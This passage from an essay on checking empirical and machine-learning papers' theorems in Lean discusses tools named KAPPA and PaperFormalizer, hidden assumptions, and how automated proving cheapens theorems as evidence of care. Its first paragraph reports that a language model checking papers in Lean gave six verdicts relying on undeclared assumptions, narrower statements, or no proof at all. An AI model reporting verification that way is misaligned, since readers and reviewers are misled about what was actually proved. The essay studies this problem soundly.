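Without such safeguards, a language model can give a misleading report even when it has Lean. She and Wang gave the same three papers directly to the model KAPPA uses for reviewing and asked it to check them in Lean. It classified 20 of the 23 results correctly, while KAPPA classified all 23 correctly. But six of the model's verdicts relied on an undeclared assumption or a narrower statement than the one in the paper, or had no Lean proof. A paper that describes its results as "verified in Lean" therefore needs to include the formal statements and list every assumption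 the proofs rely on.

Sometimes only the authors can say what a statement means. For the paper on treatment effects, PaperFormalizer had to make explicit 94 interpretations that the text left unstated. It also flagged four points that the authors had to settle, including whether a constant could depend on the sample size.

Formalization can produce a complete list of a theorem's assumptions, but it can't show that they hold in the world. The main formula in the treatment-effects paper relied on the assumption that treatment was unrelated to people's potential outcomes once the analyst accounted for their observed characteristics. PaperFormalizer found an example that satisfies the paper's assumptions but has a true effect of 0.75, while the formula gives 1.5. The repaired theorem has a correct proof, but it needs a further assumption involving a source of noise that nobody can observe, so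 a careful reader may trust the formula less for real data than before.

A generalization bound in Lean includes the hypothesis that the examples are independent draws from one source. Lean checks that the bound follows from that hypothesis, but someone still has to find out whether next month's users will send the same kinds of requests as last month's. Lean would also accept a valid proof about one training algorithm in a paper that tested another, a mismatch that occurred with the guarantee for PD-DPO.

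### When theorems become cheap

The tools that check proofs can also write them. After PaperFormalizer found the five faulty results in the treatment-effects paper, it proposed a repair for each. Once the authors had accepted the repairs, it proved the new versions in Lean.

A theorem in an empirical paper used to be indirect evidence that its authors were careful. Proving it took skill and often weeks of work, and people who did that work had probably thought hard about their problem. Suppose half of all papers come from careful authors, who include a theorem 60% of the time, while careless authors include one 20% of the time. Seeing a theorem then raises the probability that the authors were careful from 50% to 75%. If AI lets careless authors include one 50% of the time, seeing a theorem raises that probability only to about 55%. These numbers are invented, but the direction of the change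 doesn't depend on them.

Automating proofs also makes it easier to choose assumptions for convenience. A theorist working by hand might try three or four simplifications, but a model can try hundreds overnight, and the paper will usually describe only the one that worked. Checking the proof in Lean doesn't reveal this, because the proof is valid. Reviewers could ask authors which assumptions they tried and abandoned, or authors could commit to a set of assumptions before looking for a proof, much as medical researchers register a trial before they collect data.

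The same tools can make theorems more useful if authors use them to weaken assumptions. KAPPA's finding about the sampling algorithm gave the exact range in which a condition fails, which is much more informative than saying that it "may not always hold". The tools also make it easier to provide the proof Duhem demanded, that the conclusion survives small errors in the premises. Such a proof would turn part of the fourth link into mathematics that Lean can check, though authors would still have to measure how large the errors are.

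For the theorem about iterative RLHF, for example, reviewers can now reasonably ask for a version that requires the reward model's loss to be strongly convex only near the parameters that retraining reaches, and for a measurement of the curvature there.
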